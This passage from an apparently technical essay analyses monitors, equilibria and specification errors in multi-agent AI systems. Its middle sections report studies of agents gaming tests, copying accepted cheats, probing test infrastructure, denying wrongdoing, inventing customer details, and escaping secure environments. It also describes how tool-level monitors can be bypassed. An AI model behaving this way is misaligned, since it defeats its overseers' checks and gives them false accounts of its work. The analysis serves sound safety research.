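Xia and colleagues also measured the effect of the check by using the same monitor on 15 tasks, with protocols that had passed the check and protocols that had not. Deadlocks and livelocks occurred in 14.1 per cent of runs with the protocols that had passed, compared with 31.1 per cent with the others. The benefit of a checked protocol was greater for weaker models. When they replaced GPT-5 mini with the smaller GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to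 36 points for the other two designs.

### Violations that the rules do not name

A monitor can block only the steps that its rules describe. In one of the retail tasks that Sah and colleagues examined, a customer declined to give personal details. The agent, which had no monitor, made up the name John Doe and the postcode 12345, and the shop's lookup tool accepted them. A rule that only requires a lookup before any change to an order would have allowed this, because the lookup took place.

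Agent-C's rule for reading orders is stricter because the customer found by the lookup must own the order. But the rule still does not verify who is typing, so an agent can satisfy it by finding or guessing the real owner's email address. Sah and colleagues propose a monitor that accepts an identifier only if it appeared earlier in the session, which would have stopped John Doe. Such a monitor would fill a gap, since Dantas and colleagues compared seven enforcement and verification systems and found that six did not check whether credentials were genuine and the seventh, Agent-C, did so only in part.

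General-purpose tools create a similar gap. If a rule forbids the tool that deletes customer records, an agent that can also run its own programs can write one that deletes them. Two arrows then lead to the same forbidden vertex, and a rule that names tools lets the monitor remove only one. To remove the other, the owners would have to take away the agent's permission to delete records, so that the database rejects the request however it is sent.

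The published evidence also covers much smaller problems than many agents now handle. In the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, systems with verified plans dealt with 5 to 30 actions. Only two of the verification studies concerned several agents, and both merged the agents into a single automaton. Merging them is enough when their specifications are compatible, but it does not show which of the moves permitted by a monitor agents with conflicting goals would choose. Neither study used an equilibrium concept to predict those choices.

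## Agents whose payoffs are unknown and whose environment changes

An analyst has to know an agent's goal to predict which of its permitted moves it will choose. The model assumes that everyone knows each agent's specification, that the arena never changes and that every agent sees the whole history. Language-model agents can violate all three assumptions. But different conclusions depend on different assumptions, so a system that violates one assumption may still keep some of its guarantees.

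### What a trained agent pursues

An agent can learn a different goal from the one specified even when its training reward is computed directly from the specification. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyses agents that receive a reward of 1 if an episode ends in success and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, so a success after *T* steps is worth only γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, a success after 100 steps is worth about 0.37. The agent therefore prefers a shortcut with a 50% chance of immediate success to a careful route that always succeeds after 100 steps. Setting γ to 1 or giving every episode the same length removes this bias.

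Nobody writes down a language model's goal in this form. Testers have to infer it from behaviour, and good behaviour often fits several goals. A coding agent whose goal is to follow its instructions and one whose goal is only to pass the tests will both submit correct code, as long as correct code passes.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used programming problems that separate the two goals. One visible test in each problem expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing special code for the test inputs. Agents that could not complete the task were supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. The study counted agents as cheating if they made the faulty test pass anyway. In the team conditions, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs, which usually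 labelled each program as accepted or rejected.

The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The table gives results from several of these experiments for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

| What the agent saw before submitting | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

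In the first round of one team experiment, 33 per cent of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that had an empty record and did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

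No simple specification fits these results. An agent whose goal was to follow the written rule would never cheat. One aiming only to pass the tests would also cheat when working alone, and one aiming only for acceptance would have little reason to copy a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission and that the record also supplies a working method. Whatever the cause, an analyst who inferred this model's goal from single-agent tests would have poorly predicted its behaviour in a team.

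Other models reacted differently. A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17 to 58 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In an equilibrium with punishments, the other agents respond to a deviation by making it unprofitable, but many of the agents in Vaid's experiments copied it instead. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled programs of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent.

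Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In a separate team experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent did when it was marked as accepted in the record. These figures come from one kind of task with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. They do not show how often such a chain would start in a deployed system.

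### Cheating rates and what they predict

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security startup's public record of safety tests, reports the average share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios for 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the results for five of the models in the table. The last column assumes ten independent runs, each in a scenario picked at random.

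| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one cheat in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

A cheating rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's 84 cases with an accepted cheat, but it cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. Part of the difference could be chance, since no cheating in 84 cases is consistent with a rate of about 3.5 per cent. The tasks also differ. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

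Clearer instructions can reduce cheating, but they don't make the written rule the agent's goal. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating.

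Asking the agents about their conduct is not a reliable check either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, four of the models each cheated in 9.1 to 14.1 per cent of 475 runs, and most models would not admit any wrongdoing afterwards.

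### Agents that know their payoffs

An analyst may fail to predict an agent's moves even if the agent's instructions state its payoffs exactly. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested this for negotiations over two common standards. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Neither standard governs whether a negotiation's result is efficient or whether an agent can gain by lying.

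In one experiment, three bidders submitted secret bids in an auction. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value was the best strategy whatever the others did. The bidder with the highest value, 90, bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions when the model was Llama 4 Scout. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so in only one of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's guarantee of truthful bidding does not automatically transfer to language models. However, the wrong bids may not have cost the bidder anything. If the other two bid their true values of 40 and 65, any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65, so a bid of 75 or 100 does as well as the truthful bid of 90. Against other rival bids, a bidder that offers 75 would lose an item worth 90 to a rival that offers 80, and one that offers 100 would pay 95 for it if a rival offers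 95.

In a second experiment, agents did fall short of the highest possible combined value. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. One valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, each gets 200. An even split gives each 150, so together they get 75 per cent of the maximum. With a fixed message format and a program that checked every message, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 78.2 per cent of the maximum and Llama 4 Scout 82.8 per cent. The program could reject malformed offers but could not make the agents look for better deals.

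### Where a wrong specification does damage

The harm from a wrong specification depends on whether the agent is supposed to succeed or fail. In the deployment-slot example, the coordinator deters A from appealing by giving the slot to B. Suppose that training has rewarded A whenever the server assigns the slot to anyone, perhaps because this closes a ticket. A's real specification then holds at both slot vertices, so neither of the coordinator's choices punishes A for appealing. A's value at the start is now 1 instead of 0, so A succeeds in every equilibrium and the coordinator fails. The arena and the coordinator's table are unchanged, and the only error is in the specification of an agent that is supposed to fail under the payoff list.

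To show that an agent with a payoff of 0 cannot gain by deviating, an analyst has to know how its real specification fares under every deviation it could try. A payoff of 1 requires less knowledge. If the agent's real specification holds almost surely when everyone follows the profile, the agent cannot gain by deviating, so the analyst doesn't need to know the rest of the specification.

An all-ones profile can still lose its stability. In the release example, suppose the builder really wants to make at least one quick change. Its real payoff is then 0 if it always works carefully, and it can raise this to 1 by working quickly once. The reviewer's and the operator's specifications still hold with probability one as long as the builder follows its table, because that depends only on the tables and the arrows. The error about the builder's payoff removes only the reason to expect the builder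 to keep following its table.

A monitor that deletes "quick" protects the other two agents whatever the builder really wants.

### Wrong probabilities and missing transitions

Binary results depend only on which transitions have positive probability, so errors in the sizes of those probabilities don't affect them. The results also hold if the probabilities change over time, as long as none falls below some fixed positive limit.

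Fractional payoffs are much more sensitive. In the server example, the planner and the analyst each succeed half the time if they leave, so both are willing to stay if a fair coin decides who gets the slot. If leaving succeeds 51 per cent of the time, each will stay only if it gets the slot with probability at least 0.51. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so no equilibrium gives the supervisor payoff 1.

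A transition missing from the model can also overturn a binary result. In the skip-review example, the operator can block every unreviewed change at the gate, and the payoffs are 0, 1, 1. Now suppose the builder still has an old deployment key, which adds a transition from s directly to live. The builder's value at s rises from 0 to 1, and the payoffs become 1, 0, 0. The operator's strategy at the gate is still correct, but the builder bypasses the gate.

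Whether a missing arrow matters to an equilibrium depends on who would use it.

| Arrow missing from the model | Effect on the equilibrium |
|---|---|
| A move of an agent with payoff 1 | None, because the agent has nothing to gain |
| A move of an agent with payoff 0 | It may give the agent a profitable deviation |
| A transition at a chance vertex | It may lead to a violation even if every agent follows the profile |

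By contrast, a supervisor that can secure its specification against all the other agents has a guarantee that does not depend on their goals. It does depend on a complete list of their moves, because an overlooked move by any of them could break it. An all-ones equilibrium survives an overlooked move if the agents' specifications are right, because no agent has a reason to use it. Owners who are unsure about their agents' goals should therefore prefer control by a supervisor, but they then have to be more certain about which moves the agents' permissions allow.

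Such gaps occur in practice. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Closing the known routes can make agents look for others. In Kouremetis's experiments, cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure when prompts forbade it.

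### New tools, new models and new agents

A complete system may later gain transitions, for example when an agent receives a new tool. The agent's new moves can be treated like moves that were missing from the model. If the agent has payoff 1, the equilibrium still holds, but if it has payoff 0, the owners have to recompute its values. New moves can only make agents more effective at helping to punish others. But any safety guarantee based on control has to be checked again, whichever agent receives the tool.

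Replacing the model behind an agent does not change the arrows, but it changes the strategy and possibly the goal. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that an update could change how a negotiation works without the protocol showing it. In their auctions, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most under both models, so an owner who watched only the results would not have noticed the difference in bidding. An update cannot change the moves if a program enforces the agent's table, but if the model chooses among several permitted moves, the equilibrium needs to be checked again.

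Restarting an agent can remove a habit of cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved from one problem to a new one with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. But a restart does not clear the shared record, and a fresh agent that reads an accepted cheat there is likely to copy it.

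Agents may also join and leave. A finite arena can represent this if the number of agents is limited. A system with places for 20 agents has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of occupied and empty places, and each combination needs its own copy of the rest of the arena. Without a limit, the arena is infinite and the theorems about finite arenas don't apply.

When an agent leaves, a punishment that depended on it may no longer be possible. If the coordinator in the deployment-slot example goes offline and the server automatically gives the slot to whoever appeals, A appeals and gets it. If the operator in the release example goes offline, no outage occurs, but the releases stop. The owners can include such failures in the arena as chance transitions and then use the test to find which specifications can still hold.

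### What the agents cannot see

Agents often see only part of what happens. Suppose reviewed and unreviewed changes arrive at the same gate and look identical to the operator. The operator can still keep unreviewed changes from going live by blocking everything, but this also blocks every release. Agents can also base punishments only on what they observe, so an equilibrium that relies on recognising a deviation may no longer exist.

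A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a single agent in this position. The agent can track the set of vertices where the token might be. To meet a safety specification, it makes a move only if the move is safe from every vertex in the set. These sets also contain enough information for a Büchi specification, and an algorithm decides whether the agent can satisfy it almost surely. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of vertices, and 30 vertices have more than a billion subsets.

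For a co-Büchi specification, no algorithm can decide this. One difficulty is that hidden information can make unlimited memory useful. For example, suppose half of all changes are faulty, and a test detects a faulty change only half the time. The operator must keep releasing changes forever, but only finitely many of them may be faulty. A parity specification expresses this requirement with priority 1 for a faulty release, 2 for a sound one and 3 for everything else.

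The operator can require a change to pass *k* tests before the *k*-th release and discard any change that fails one. A change that has passed *k* tests is faulty with probability 1/(2ᵏ + 1). These probabilities have a finite sum, so the operator almost surely releases only finitely many faulty changes. If the operator has finite memory and keeps releasing changes, the probability that a release is faulty stays above some fixed positive number, so faulty releases almost surely continue forever. If the operator could see the faults, it could reject faulty changes without tests or memory.

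The problem becomes decidable if the agent must use a finite-state strategy. In *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) prove that this restricted problem is EXPTIME-complete for parity specifications, and that exponentially many memory states are enough. For the operator with the imperfect test, the algorithm would correctly output that no finite-state strategy works.

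Agents that observe different things face a harder problem, even if they share a goal. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide whether two components that receive separate inputs can together satisfy a temporal-logic specification. In their proof, the environment signals each component to output the successive states of a computer program, and neither can observe which state the other is outputting. The specification requires their outputs to be consistent, so the components can satisfy it only by simulating the program correctly.

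Algorithms exist for systems without randomness if the agents can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. Even then, each additional agent can add another level of exponential growth to the running time.

### Learning strategies in an unknown game

If the transition probabilities are unknown, agents can learn strategies by playing. Adalat and colleagues study this for games with a deadline and simultaneous moves. They translate each agent's specification into an automaton that tracks the episode and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the specification holds. Without discounting, the average reward equals the probability that the specification holds. They seek an approximate equilibrium in which a designated agent's specification holds with at least a required probability.

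Their convergence theorem covers Nash-Q, a learning method that estimates the payoffs of every combination of actions in every situation. It treats each situation as a one-round game, picks an equilibrium of that game, and uses its payoffs to update the estimates for earlier situations. The amount any agent could gain by deviating tends to zero under two main conditions:

- The method keeps trying every combination of actions in every situation that can occur.
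- Small errors in the estimates cause only small changes in the payoffs of the equilibrium it picks.

The second condition can fail if a situation has several equilibria and a tiny error makes the method switch between them. Even if the method converges, the designated agent may end up below its threshold.

Adalat and colleagues tested several learning methods on eight games. Nash-Q finished on only one, a small repeated game in which two hunters have to cooperate to catch a stag. It ran out of time after 96 hours on the others. The faster methods have no general convergence guarantee, so the researchers tested the finished strategies separately.

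To estimate an agent's success probability, they run *n* new episodes with the strategies fixed. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of the observed share. For 1,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, this is 0.043. In one pursuit game, an agent met its specification in every test episode, which proves a success probability of at least 0.957 at this confidence level. A sharper formula for samples without a failure would give about 0.997. With the researchers' formula, a lower bound of 0.999 takes about 1.8 million episodes without a failure. No finite number of episodes gives a lower bound of 1, so this method can never certify that a specification holds with probability one.

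Stability was tested by training each agent further, with the other agents kept fixed, to see whether it could improve. In a game about harvesting from a shared resource, this search found total gains of 0.206, although the aim was for no agent to gain more than 0.05. In most of the other games, it found almost none. But a limited search can miss a profitable deviation, so the strategies in these games have not been proven to be approximate equilibria.

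### Listing the transitions that may exist

Probability-one results are possible without full knowledge of the arena if the analyst can list every transition that might exist. The robust models that He and Parker use allow uncertain probabilities but require the support to be known. To handle an uncertain support, we can divide the arrows into certain ones and possible ones and adapt the all-ones algorithm as follows:

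- When it looks for dangers, it treats every possible arrow at a chance vertex as present.
- When it looks for a path to the target, or checks that the token can visit all of a component, it uses only certain arrows.

A positive answer is then correct whichever of the possible arrows exist, because no unexpected arrow leads to a deleted vertex and progress never depends on an arrow that may be absent. For an agent with payoff 0, the analyst likewise counts all possible arrows in the agent's favour and none in favour of the agents that punish it.

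In the release example, suppose a deployment can fail and return the token to d. The answer is still yes, because the operator can try again. If careful work can cause an outage, the answer becomes no, and the analyst knows to investigate that transition.

This method can be too cautious because it doesn't account for what agents might learn as they go. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues study multiple-environment models, which contain a finite list of complete candidate arenas. A single controller must succeed in whichever arena is real, and it may use its observations to find out which one that is. Because the model has only one controller, it suits the all-ones list but not punishments. Neither approach helps with a transition that nobody listed.

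### Checking again after each change

Owners can repeat the test whenever they add a tool, replace a model or admit an agent. If they do this before each change takes effect, a safety specification can hold with probability one across any number of changes. They have to test from the token's current vertex as well as from the start. For example, if an update makes deployments risky, the operator can stay safe by waiting at d, but a deployment already under way may be at a vertex that step 1 deletes in the new arena. The owners should then delay the update until the token is at a vertex that survives.

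For parity specifications, repeated checks guarantee less. If the changes eventually stop, only the last arena matters, because the specification depends on what happens infinitely often. If the changes never stop, the specification may fail even if every version passes its check. In the release example, the token takes four moves to get from s to the release vertex. If the owners update the system after every three moves and restart it at s, no release ever happens.

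Checking the arena does not reveal whether the model's behaviour has changed, so the owners also need new tests of the model. A few runs can reveal a large change. If a model bids truthfully in one auction out of 30, it has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of doing so three times in a row, so three truthful bids in a row would strongly suggest that its behaviour had changed. Small changes take many more runs to detect. If an update doubled a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent, the owners would need about 2,900 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level.
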